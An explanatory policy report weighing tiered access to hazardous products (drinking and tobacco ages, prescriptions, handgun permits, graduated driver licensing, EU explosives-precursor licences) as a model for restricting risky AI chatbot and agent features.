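# Tiered access to hazardous products as a model for restricting risky AI features

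## What is tiered access, and how can it be judged?

Tiered access means rules that let some people use a product or feature and bar others, based on who they are or what they have shown. Many countries let shops sell alcohol only to adults and let pharmacies supply strong painkillers only on prescription. In Britain, a private buyer needs a licence for certain strong acids. Legislators and AI companies have begun to apply the same method to software, where the restricted item can be a single feature. A feature here means a behaviour that a company can switch on or off for a given user, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. New York has passed a law that restricts chatbot features by age. How far the older rules can serve as a model depends on how each affects buyers and whether it prevents harm.

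### From open sale to prohibition

Australia covers the whole range in one official system. *Scheduling basics*, from the country's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), explains that medicines and chemicals are sorted into numbered schedules by how much control public safety requires. *Poisonings*, a page from the public health information service Healthdirect, gives examples. Pharmacies keep smaller packs of paracetamol on the shelves and larger packs behind the counter, where the buyer has to speak to a pharmacist. Tramadol needs a prescription, and a doctor who prescribes morphine may also need a special permit. A stricter schedule covers substances that are illegal outside approved research, and the strictest covers chemicals that nobody may use at all.

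Other countries divide the range differently, so a product's tier depends on national custom as well as on the product. The United States has had only two classes of medicine since 1951, prescription and over-the-counter. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, compared 86 drugs across five countries in *Nonprescription Drugs* (2009). The United States required a prescription for more of them than Australia or Britain did, but it also allowed more of them on open shelves than any of the other four countries.

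Four regimes lie between open sale and prohibition. An age gate restricts a product to people above a set age, as with cigarettes. DPMP's *Drug laws and regulations* (2024), from a drug policy research group at the University of New South Wales, classes alcohol and tobacco as "commercial models", in which profit-seeking shops sell them legally under a few rules, including an age limit. Every age gate needs age assurance, meaning a method of establishing age. Shops check identity documents, while online services may also estimate age from a face, read a signal from the user's device, or infer age from behaviour. *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate* (Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff, 2025) treats an age gate as a conditional, "if [age], then [governance rules]", so a young user might get stricter privacy settings or need a parent's consent rather than be refused.

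Behind-the-counter products can be bought without a prescription, but only from a seller who checks the buyer, limits the quantity or keeps a record. Examples include large packs of paracetamol and, in the United States, the decongestant pseudoephedrine. For prescription products, the buyer must bring an order from a doctor or other authorised professional.

A licence is permission that an authority gives a named person in advance, after a check or test, and can withdraw. A driving licence is a familiar example. Business Companion, a British guide to trading law, describes the rules on chemicals that people can turn into explosives or poisons. Under these rules, a householder who wants a drain cleaner made with strong sulfuric acid needs a Home Office licence that covers the chemical, the amount and the intended use. An authority can also license the seller, as it does with pubs. The *Blueprint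 exec summary* by Transform, a British group that campaigns to replace drug prohibition with regulation, distinguishes licensed shops from licensed premises, where customers also consume the product.

More than one regime can apply to the same sale. A plumber buying that acid for work needs no licence, but must still be at least 18, and the shop must check that the business is real.

### What a restriction can do

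A restriction can screen people out, add delay, cap quantity, create a record, or make someone answerable. Most regimes combine several of these functions.

Screening sorts buyers before the sale. Checking age costs little, but age is a crude criterion because it indicates little about the individual buyer. A doctor's judgement about one patient is more precise but far more expensive.

Delay gives a buyer time to reconsider and other people time to notice. Waiting periods for guns are meant to create this delay, while prescriptions create it as a by-product because the patient has to see someone first.

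A cap on quantity limits the damage one purchase can do, which makes sense where harm rises with the dose. But buyers can easily get around a cap on its own by going to another shop, so caps tend to need records of purchases.

Poison sellers have long kept records of their buyers. Under Ireland's *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791*, a buyer of arsenic signed the seller's book. If harm followed and the apothecary had died, a court could accept the book as evidence once someone had proved the handwriting. A record deters only people who fear being traced, so it may stop a poisoner but offers little protection to a buyer who plans to take the poison themselves.

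Answerability means penalizing someone who could have prevented the harm. British shops commit a crime if they sell corrosives to anyone under 18. Lawrence and colleagues would similarly make technology companies liable in civil court for harm to minors if the companies failed to take reasonable steps to keep minors out or to apply suitable rules. They consider licensing effective but burdensome to run. Liability is less burdensome, they think, but courts may enforce it too little or too much.

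| Regime | Everyday example | Functions it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Open sale | Coffee | None beyond ordinary product law |
| Age gate | Cigarettes | Screening by age; an answerable seller |
| Behind-the-counter sale | Large pack of paracetamol | A brief check; often a quantity cap and a record |
| Prescription | Tramadol | Screening by medical need; delay; quantity cap; record; an answerable prescriber |
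| Buyer's licence | Strong acid drain cleaner | Screening; delay before the first purchase; quantity cap; record; a permission the holder can lose |
| Prohibition | Heroin | Screening out of almost everyone; criminal penalties |

These are the intended functions, but a 1995 GAO study of pharmacy-only sale in ten countries found that the safeguards were easy to get around and that pharmacists' advice was infrequent and incomplete.

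### Harm to the user and harm to others

Arsenic can kill the buyer or somebody else, and the justification for restricting it depends on which of them is at risk. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though friends may still argue and plead.

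Mill discussed the sale of poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but a ban would also affect innocent people who buy it for useful purposes. He accepted a warning label, because no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous. He also accepted a register of the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, because it barely hinders honest buyers and makes undetected crime much harder. He rejected requiring a medical certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He also allowed restrictions tailored to one person, so someone convicted of violence while drunk could be punished just for being drunk again.

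Restricting adults for their own good can be criticized as paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do that person good. A rule aimed at the seller can still be paternalistic, such as a law that protects people who knowingly choose to smoke by stopping a company from making cigarettes. The same would be true of a law that stopped an AI company from offering adults a feature they wanted, if the reason were the adults' own welfare.

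Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives two liberal objections to paternalism. The practical objection is that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or less good than refusing it altogether. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, even when it works. Evidence that a restriction saves lives can answer the practical objection but not the one based on autonomy, and many arguments about drugs, gambling and now chatbots go wrong because they don't distinguish the two.

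Some restrictions survive both objections. Soft paternalism permits interference only to find out whether a choice is voluntary and informed. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Once he understands the danger, soft paternalism lets him cross. This view can justify a pharmacist's question or a short delay, but not a permanent refusal. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop a man who knows the risk. Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar, defends such interference under seven conditions and responds to the objections that it starts a slippery slope, that people are the best judges of their own good, and that they develop by choosing. Addiction is probably the strongest case for hard paternalism, since a restriction now may protect the person's ability to choose later.

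Even Mill exempted anyone below the legal age of adulthood. Interference with a competent adult's choices has to be justified, whereas with a child the burden of proof falls on whoever opposes protection. Early choices can also limit a person's freedom as an adult. The British health service reports in *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated 2026) that about 83% of smokers start in their teens, and that starting young makes quitting harder. An ordinary age gate respects both sides of this argument reasonably well, because it protects the young and requires adults only to prove their age.

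Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 departs from that bargain. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become. In 2050 a shop will be allowed to sell tobacco to a customer of 42 but not to one of 40. The health service's case for the law is mostly about teenagers, but for most of the time it is in force the rule will restrict adults. A liberal can consistently accept the case for age limits and reject the case for this law.

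### The three tests

In *Assessing alternative drug control regimes*, MacCoun, Reuter and Schelling (1996) complained that the drug debate was stuck at two extremes, harsh prohibition and sweeping legalization, with no explicit way to compare the options in between. They sketched a framework of costs and benefits for making that comparison. This report uses three tests to compare options: effectiveness, equity and evasion.

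Effectiveness means harm averted, not sales prevented. The two can move in opposite directions. Transform makes a related point about drugs, where the number of users is a poor stand-in for the total harm. Suppose a rule blocks *B* purchases, each of which would have done an average harm *h*. A share *d* of the blocked buyers turn to another source, where each purchase does *k* times as much harm. Then

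harm averted = *B* × *h* × (1 − *dk*)

and the rule helps only if *dk* is less than 1. Take 1,000 sales, of which a rule stops 400. If a quarter of those buyers go to a source five times as dangerous, *dk* is 1.25. Sales through the regulated channel have fallen by 40%, and total harm has risen by 10%. The sum assumes that blocked buyers are average ones. A screen that catches the most dangerous buyers does better than this, and one that mostly turns away careful people does worse.

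Equity concerns who is wrongly refused or burdened. Mill saw that a higher price is a prohibition for people who cannot pay it, and a fee, a journey or a missing document works in the same way. Who is burdened depends on how people would otherwise get the product. In the American debate over a behind-the-counter class of drugs, supporters told GAO that uninsured people would gain, since they could get more drugs without paying for a doctor's visit. Opponents said that rural areas with few pharmacies would lose drugs that might otherwise have reached ordinary shops, and that customers would avoid raising sensitive matters at a counter with no privacy. Both can be right, because the new tier makes access easier for people who used to need a prescription and harder for people who would have bought from an open shelf.

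Evasion covers who gets around the rule and where they go. Older friends can buy cigarettes for people who are under age, so British tobacco law makes such purchases an offence. Sellers of corrosives may not deliver to parcel lockers, where nobody can easily check the age of the person collecting. When blocked users move to another source, which is called displacement, that source may be safer or more dangerous than the restricted one. Some evasion does not prove that a rule has failed. Mill wrote that a ban never closes gambling-houses but can force them into enough secrecy that only people who look for them will find them. That may be useful if casual customers account for much of the harm, but of little use if determined ones do.

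### The AI features in question

An AI model is a computer program, usually built by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions. A chatbot is a product that lets a person converse with such a model. A companion chatbot can sustain a social or emotional relationship with its user over time. The feature that makes this possible is persistent companionship, which relies chiefly on memory that carries over between sessions. An unfiltered persona is an AI character with weaker limits on sexual, violent or abusive content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Agentic actions are the steps an agent takes in the world for a user, such as making payments, sending messages or running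 code.

Companionship features and unfiltered personas mainly put the user at risk, so restricting them for adults directly raises the paternalism objection. An agent's actions can injure strangers, so they are closer to Mill's example of poisons. Companies have already built something like a buyer's licence for such capabilities. In a verified-access programme, a company relaxes its safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for cybersecurity work.

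All of these checks need a company that controls the user's access to the model. There may be no such company for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), modify it, and run it without the developer's supervision. A teenager who is refused access to a commercial chatbot can install an open-weight model on a home computer and use it without an age check.

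## Does licensing buyers and users reduce harm?

Licensing places more demands on buyers than any other regime between open sale and prohibition, so justifying it requires good evidence that it prevents harm. The best evidence comes from licensing for handguns and young drivers in the United States. States introduced or dropped licence requirements at different times, so researchers can compare them, and officials count gun deaths and fatal crashes fairly reliably.

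### From application to withdrawal

Under US federal law, a person who buys a gun from a licensed dealer fills in a form, and the dealer asks the FBI to check it. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that the check normally takes minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law requires no check when one private person sells a gun to another.

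A purchaser licence, or permit-to-purchase, adds a stage before the sale. Crifasi, Topazian and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in *Firearm Purchaser Licensing Laws and Firearm Deaths Among Adolescents and Emerging Adults*. The buyer applies to the state or local police and often gives fingerprints. The police then have more than three days to search local, state and federal records. Some states also require first-time buyers to take safety training. A licence holder can then buy a gun from a dealer or a private seller, neither of whom may sell to an unlicensed buyer.

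If a licence expires after a set period, the holder has to pass the check again to renew it, which catches people who have been in trouble since the last check. The authority can also withdraw a licence between renewals if it hears about the trouble. Expiry and withdrawal both work better for cars than for guns, because a driver needs a valid licence for every trip, whereas a purchase permit matters only on the day of the sale, and losing it does not remove a gun from the house. According to a review by the research institute RAND, summarized in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), gun bans for people under domestic violence restraining orders have stronger evidence behind them where the law also makes those people surrender the guns they own.

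### Handgun permits in Connecticut and Missouri

In October 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit for handgun purchases, including private ones. Applicants had to pass a background check and a safety course. Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff since 1921, but repealed the requirement in August 2007.

Gun homicide was falling across the United States in the mid-1990s, so a simple comparison of Connecticut before and after 1995 would give the law too much credit. Researchers have mostly used the synthetic-control method instead. They take a pool of states that did not change their law and give each a weight, *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. A computer picks the weights so that the weighted average follows Connecticut's homicide rate as closely as possible in the years before the law. The researchers then keep the weights fixed and follow the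 average forward:

estimated effect in a year = Connecticut's rate − sum of (*w* × rate) over the other states

To test whether chance could produce a gap that large, the researchers repeat the comparison for states that passed no such law. The method cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed only in Connecticut at about the same time.

Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, estimated that the law cut firearm homicides by 40% over its first ten years. They compared Connecticut with a weighted average of other states. According to Guo (2015), *Gun killings fell by 40% after Connecticut passed this law*, a newspaper account of the study, that average was mostly Rhode Island, with some Maryland and small contributions from three other states. Guo puts the number of lives saved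 at 296.

*Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), from the NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, accused the researchers of picking years and variables to suit their conclusion. RealClearPolicy's *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?* (2015) objected that total homicides matter more than gun homicides, because killers might switch weapons. The study found no evidence of a change in killings by other means, which is a reasonable reply to this objection. A harder problem is that Connecticut raised the age for buying a handgun to 21 in the same package, so the permit requirement may not account for the whole effect.

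*Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and added Missouri. For Connecticut, it estimated a smaller fall in firearm homicide, 27.8%, and a fall of 23.2% to 40.5% in firearm suicide. After Missouri repealed its licensing law, firearm homicide rose by 47.3% and firearm suicide by 23.5%. The study found no consistent change in deaths in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had widened point-of-sale background checks without requiring a licence.

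Homicide without a gun also rose in Missouri, by 18.1%, which is a reason to be suspicious of the state's other figures. Dropping a gun permit requirement would not obviously cause stabbings, so something else was probably pushing up violence, and the 47.3% rise in gun homicide likely includes some of that effect.

*Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) compares Missouri separately with neighbours that had higher gun homicide rates and neighbours that had lower ones. Missouri started out with a higher rate than most of its neighbours, and the recession that began around the time of the repeal might have affected violent and peaceful states differently. Between 1999–2007 and 2008–2016, Missouri's rate rose by 1.4 per 100,000 people, from 4.7 to 6.1. It rose by 0.1 in the higher-rate neighbours and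 0.5 in the lower-rate ones. Subtracting these increases from Missouri's gives an estimated effect of 0.9 to 1.3 additional deaths per 100,000, an increase of 17% to 27%.

They repeated the analysis for other states as if each had repealed a permit law on the same date. Only two of 38 states showed a bigger rise than Missouri when compared with less violent neighbours, and only one of 37 did when compared with more violent ones. Missouri also adopted a "Stand Your Ground" law, which widens the right to kill in self-defence, at the same time as the repeal. But 16 other states passed such laws within a few years, and only one of them showed a bigger rise than Missouri in either comparison. This is the most convincing work on Missouri, and its estimate is about half that of McCourt and colleagues.

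So the direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size does not. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) called the evidence for permits compelling, but noted that every synthetic-control study of them relied on the same two states. The studies also overlap in authorship, as Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University co-wrote the Rudolph, McCourt and Hasegawa papers.

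Newer studies add Maryland, which adopted a licence in 2013, and Michigan, which stopped requiring one for dealer purchases in 2012. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers people aged 15 to 24 and again finds benefits in Connecticut and harm in Missouri, but mixed results in the two new states. Crifasi and colleagues studied the same age group with two statistical methods. One put the rise in Missouri's firearm homicide at 19.95 per 100,000 and the other at 0.58, a gap too wide for either number to be quoted as the effect of a permit.

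Studies that compare many states find smaller effects or reach less certain conclusions. An analysis of 1981 to 2024 by Goh and colleagues, covered in Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry May Prevent*, found that handgun permit requirements were associated with a 7% lower firearm suicide rate. That is far below the estimates for Connecticut, and the study's design could not establish causation. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which states where gun homicide is already low or falling are more likely to pass permit laws.

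The last scheduled edition of RAND's review (2026) covered 207 studies and reported "increased confidence" that permits may reduce both firearm homicides and total homicides. According to Napoletano, RAND still rates the evidence on both outcomes as "limited", below "moderate" and "supportive". It rates the evidence on background checks for private sales as "moderate" for total homicides, even though McCourt and colleagues found no consistent benefit from checks without a licence. RAND's grades measure the strength of the research, so a small effect supported by many good studies can rank above a large one seen in two states.

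### Driving licences that widen with experience

Unlike a handgun permit, which is all or nothing, a driving licence can be granted in stages. Graduated driver licensing, which reached the United States in 1996, generally has three stages, according to the NIH, the US medical research agency. A learner first practises beside a licensed driver aged 21 or older. The learner may then drive alone under restrictions, such as not driving late at night or with other teenagers in the car. The last stage is a full licence, which some states grant only after the age of 18. Beginners can become safer only by driving, so the rules let them practise in conditions where a mistake is least likely to kill anyone.

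Licensing works for the youngest drivers. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, a national study of the years 1996 to 2007, found that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower under state laws rated good than under those rated poor. The study counted crashes per teenager, not per mile, so the laws may have saved lives partly by reducing how much teenagers drive rather than by making them better drivers.

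Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, also looked at what happened after the restrictions ended. Fatal crashes were 26% lower among 16-year-olds and 12% higher among 18-year-olds, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. The medical news service MDedge reports 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996 and 1,086 more involving 18-year-old drivers. On those figures, the increase at 18 offset about 81% of the reduction at 16. Masten told HCPLive that the programmes still saved some lives overall, but "not nearly what we thought".

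Teenagers may be waiting until 18 to get a licence, when most states no longer apply the staged rules, and so starting to drive with no supervised practice. If so, states should apply the stages to beginners of all ages. Or the restrictions may leave teenagers who do go through the stages with too little experience of driving at night and with passengers, in which case states should change the stages.

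*Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites a second study, by Fell and colleagues, that also found more fatal crashes at 18. This makes a fluke less likely but doesn't identify the cause. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* examined Ohio, which requires the stages and driver education only for applicants under 18. It found that people licensed at 18 had the highest crash rates in the first two months and the first year, while those licensed at 16 or 17 had significantly lower rates. But the study had no data on how far anyone drove, and hardly any of the older applicants had taken lessons behind the wheel, so it cannot separate the effect of training from that of age. It is fair to conclude that a rule that stops applying at a certain age gives people a reason to wait until they reach it.

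### Explosives precursors in Europe

Licences for explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can use to make bombs, are much harder to evaluate. Since February 2021, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has barred the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, but a member state may license purchases of some of them instead of banning them completely. As in Britain, trade buyers need no licence.

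According to a European Parliament summary, officials deciding whether to grant a licence must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical and has a legitimate use for it, whether a weaker solution or another substance would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the Union. This test is stricter than Connecticut's because an applicant with a clean record can fail it by not needing the chemical.

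Shops must check a customer's identity and need, as EUbusiness explains, and both shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions. The duty on marketplaces matters because a marketplace may be the only party able to notice that one customer has ordered three suspicious ingredients from three sellers, even if it never handles the goods and the sellers are in other countries.

Little is known about how well shops and marketplaces comply, because published compliance rates are hard to find. The European Commission has issued guidelines and set up a monitoring programme, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) lists a deadline of 2 February 2026 under Article 21, which provides for an evaluation. Reports of suspicious sales are a poor substitute for compliance rates, since they could rise because there are more plots or because shopkeepers are more alert. Test purchases,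 in which an inspector orders a restricted acid without a licence to see whether it arrives, would be a better measure.

Even perfect compliance figures would not show how many attacks the rules prevent. A Commission report on EU Monitor lists terrorist attacks with home-made explosives, including attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Lyon in 2019, and two in England in 2017. All of them came after the EU's first precursor regulation, of 2013, so that regulation did not stop every determined attacker. Nobody knows how many others gave up. There are too few attacks to use the methods that researchers applied to Connecticut, so the case for these licences rests on the size of the possible harm and the small number of householders who need strong chemicals.

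### Fees, waits and official discretion

An honest applicant for a handgun permit may have to pay a fee, travel to a police station for fingerprints, take a course and wait. The expense and time burden people most if they are poor, paid by the hour or far from town, and don't help the authority identify who is dangerous.

Those burdens have to be weighed against the benefits and who receives them. Crifasi and colleagues report that Black Americans make up 15% of people aged 15 to 24 but half of that group's gun deaths, so a permit that worked equally well for everyone would save a disproportionate number of young Black lives. It is unclear whether permits do work equally well. The estimated fall in gun homicide among young Black people in states that adopted permits was less than half its standard error, so it could easily be zero. The NIH likewise notes that graduated licensing did not seem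 to affect all racial and ethnic groups equally.

Another problem is that officials with discretion can give similar applicants different answers. American permits to carry a gun in public used to follow one of two models. In "shall issue" states, officials had to grant a permit to anyone who met fixed criteria. In "may issue" states, they could refuse someone who met the criteria but had not shown a good enough reason. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court counted 43 "shall issue" states and six "may issue" states, with the District of Columbia also in the "may issue" group.

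New York required applicants to show "proper cause", which its courts took to mean a special need for protection beyond that of the general community. Living in a high-crime area was not enough. Robert Nash, one of the men who sued, had cited a string of recent robberies in his neighbourhood, but the licensing officer still limited him to carrying a gun for hunting, target shooting and similar outdoor activities. Applicants had little chance on appeal because the courts upheld any refusal that had a rational basis. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, ruling that people do not have to show a special need to exercise a constitutional right.

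Officials who have discretion under a statute may rarely use it to refuse applicants. Delaware's criteria also left room for judgement, yet the Court noted that the state had refused only 112 of 5,680 applications and renewals up to that point in its 2022 fiscal year, about 2%.

*Bruen* still allows licensing. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the Court left room to challenge even "shall issue" schemes if long waits or "exorbitant fees" keep ordinary people from getting a permit. It did not define what counts as a long wait or an exorbitant fee. In *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Wes Moore* (2024), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated Maryland's handgun licence as presumptively constitutional despite the delay it causes. States can also restrict carrying by other means. According to the Supreme Court in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), Hawaii had made carry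 permits almost impossible to get, and after *Bruen* it replaced its old law with new ones that achieved a similar result.

Taking away officials' discretion to refuse carry permits probably leads to more deaths. Napoletano reports that RAND now gives its highest grade to the evidence that "shall issue" laws increase total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime. The research is more mixed than that grade suggests. Degli Esposti and colleagues describe a study of 33 states that found violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after such laws, and a reply that reran the analysis and more often found decreases. Still, RAND finds stronger evidence for this effect than for the effects of purchase permits. Officials with discretion may well stop some dangerous people whom a checklist would miss, but they can also reject harmless applicants out of prejudice, and a court that accepts any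 rational basis will rarely notice.

### Stand-ins, private sales and theft

Someone who cannot pass the check can ask a friend with a clean record to buy the gun, which Americans call a straw purchase. A licence does not prevent this, since the friend can get one, and a licence for users of AI agents would have the same weakness. But a gun licence makes the favour bigger, because the friend has to apply to the police, perhaps give fingerprints, and risk being traced if the gun turns up at a crime scene.

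According to Guo, Webster attributes the Connecticut result to permits reducing the supply of guns to the black market and so raising the price, which some criminals will pay and others won't. Consistent with this, police in Missouri and neighbouring Illinois and Iowa were finding more Missouri guns at crime scenes soon after the repeal. Connecticut's law needed only to make guns harder to get for enough criminals, though the critics who predicted in 1994 that it would not take a gun from a single criminal were right that criminals could still get them.

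Rules on gun sales are easiest to ignore when the seller is a private individual. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, 21 states and the District of Columbia extend background checks to most private handgun sales. If sellers comply, the number of checks should rise when such a law takes effect. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that it rose in Delaware and Oregon, but not in Washington or Colorado. Opponents in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capital, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the law. Poor compliance is one plausible reason why studies of background checks without a licence often find no effect on deaths.

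Thieves don't apply for licenses, so licensing can reduce theft only indirectly, by leaving fewer guns or chemicals where people can steal them or by making owners report what is missing. The EU's precursor rules require reports of disappearances as well as thefts. These reports give police a chance to find a missing drum of acid before someone uses it.

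## Do age limits keep minors away from harm?

An age limit requires far less of a buyer than a licence does, and minors routinely get around it. Drinking ages still save lives, because a rule can reduce harm even if it doesn't stop most minors. The evidence for tobacco age limits is weaker. Signs of evasion have appeared within weeks of online age checks starting, but it is much harder to tell whether the checks leave children better off.

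### Deaths on either side of 21

People aged 20 years and 11 months are much like people aged 21 years and one month, except that in the United States only the older group can legally buy alcohol. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, used this fact to estimate what the drinking age does. Their method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend to the death rates of people under 21 and another to the rates of people over 21. The researchers extend both trends to the 21st birthday and measure the gap between them:

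effect of legal access = rate predicted from older ages − rate predicted from younger ages

Anything that changes gradually with age, such as income or driving experience, cannot produce a sudden gap at the birthday.

When people turned 21, the number of days on which they drank rose by 21% and deaths rose by 9%. Road deaths rose by 14%, suicides by 15%, and alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%. Just before turning 21, people were already drinking on about 83% as many days as just afterwards. The drinking age therefore prevented only about a sixth of drinking days, but that was enough to keep deaths about 8% lower.

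*Alcohol-Induced Deaths and the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (DeSimone, 2017) repeats the comparison for 2007 to 2015, using deaths from causes that only drinking can produce, such as alcohol poisoning. These deaths rose by 30% to 50% at 21, with no consistent jump at any other age from 17 to 25. The rise in suicides was no longer statistically significant, so the case for the drinking age should rest mainly on crashes and poisoning. DeSimone estimates that a drinking age of 21 instead of 18 saved at least 79 lives a year, assuming that the effect of gaining legal access at 21 is a good guide to the effect at 18.

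The drinking age might only postpone deaths until people can drink legally, which could explain the jump in deaths at 21. Stricter licensing for young drivers seems to have moved some fatal crashes from age 16 to 18. If the drinking age works the same way, lowering it to 18 would move the jump without adding to the total number of deaths. In 2008, a group of American college presidents went further and argued that drinking at 18 to 20 would be less dangerous if it were legal.

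Changes in the US drinking age suggest that age limits reduce harm and do not merely postpone drinking. Between 1970 and 1975, 29 states lowered their drinking ages, and *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996) reports that teenage traffic crashes then increased significantly. In 1984 Congress pressed states to raise the age to 21, and by 1988 all 50 had a drinking age of 21. According to *Preventing Impaired Driving*, 20 of 29 studies of these increases in the drinking age found significant falls in crashes among people under 21. It also cites research finding that people aged 21 to 25 drank less if they had grown up in a state with a drinking age of 21. If the law had only delayed their drinking, they should have caught up by then.

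Most teenagers kept drinking despite the drinking-age law. The share of high school seniors who had drunk alcohol in the past year fell from 88% in 1980 to 75% in 1997, and the share who had recently had five or more drinks on one occasion fell from 41% to 31%. Other things changed over those 17 years, so we cannot credit the law with the whole decline.

Heavy drinking probably matters more for deaths than the number of drinkers does. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman's *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* found that Canada's drinking age, which is 18 or 19 depending on the province, significantly reduces deaths among young men but has a much smaller effect on women. It also substantially reduces extreme drinking among men but not among women. A limit that lets a teenager have two beers but makes it hard to get a dozen could produce this pattern.

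### Raising the tobacco age to 21

Cigarettes take decades to kill, so researchers can't measure the effect of an age limit by looking for a jump in deaths at the legal smoking age. They measure smoking instead and infer the benefit to health. Needham, a town in Massachusetts, raised its tobacco age to 21 in 2005, Hawaii became the first state to do so in 2016, and the federal government followed in December 2019. Because these laws took effect at different times, researchers could compare places with and without them.

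The most favourable evidence comes from Hansen and colleagues, who studied state Tobacco 21 laws using surveys from 2009 to 2019. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* translates their findings into a 34% fall in smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds, with a plausible range of 15% to 53%. According to *Beyond Tobacco Prevention*, Hansen and colleagues also found effects on younger teenagers, but no evidence that more people quit. The laws seem to help people who have not started smoking but do little for 18-year-olds who already smoke.

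*Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) was less encouraging. It combined seven estimates from four studies of people aged 11 to 20 and found that the smoking rate was one percentage point lower under the laws. The difference was not statistically significant, since the data were consistent with anything from a fall of three points to a rise of 0.3. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a one-point fall is a reduction of a fifth where 5% of young people smoke, and few 11-year-olds smoke under any law. Still, the pooled result makes it hard to accept 34% as the typical effect.

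One argument for setting the minimum tobacco age at 21 was that it would protect younger teenagers, who are less likely to know a 21-year-old than an 18-year-old. In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, predicted from simulations that a national age of 21 would cut tobacco use at ages 15 to 17 by 25%, according to *Geographical distribution and social determinants of Tobacco 21 policy adoption*. But Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, rated the evidence of an effect as moderate in quality for ages 18 to 20 and low for ages 11 to 17.

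Differences in enforcement probably explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues describe a study that found state laws had no overall effect on smoking, but that smoking was lower where the law required shops to hold a tobacco licence, set penalties for violations and let towns add stricter rules. Effects can also fade. In Needham, youth smoking fell faster than in nearby areas for five years but not afterwards, possibly because there was little smoking left to prevent.

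England's results with a lower age limit look better. When it raised the tobacco age from 16 to 18 in October 2007, smoking fell more among 16- and 17-year-olds than in older groups, according to *Who would be targeted by increasing the legal age of sale*. For vaping, *A systematic review for the impacts of global approaches* found mixed results across ten studies. In one, youth vaping grew 3.1 percentage points less in Canadian provinces with an age limit than in those without, while Florida's limit made no significant difference among school students.

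The US Food and Drug Administration's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026) reports that tobacco use among American teenagers fell between 2022 and 2025, although about 2 million school students still used some tobacco product. The federal minimum age for buying tobacco did not change during those years, so it cannot by itself explain why use fell when it did.

### Test purchases and obliging friends

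US states send underage decoys into shops to find out how many will sell them tobacco. A state can lose part of a federal grant if more than about 20% of shops sell to the decoys. In the California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025), 14.2% of shops sold to decoys aged 16 to 20, down from 18.9% a year earlier. The rate for tobacco and vape shops was 28.5%. Indiana University's *Tobacco product sales to underage Hoosiers hit 12-year low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 10.5%, and North Dakota Health and Human Services (2025) counted 32 successful purchases in 373 attempts.

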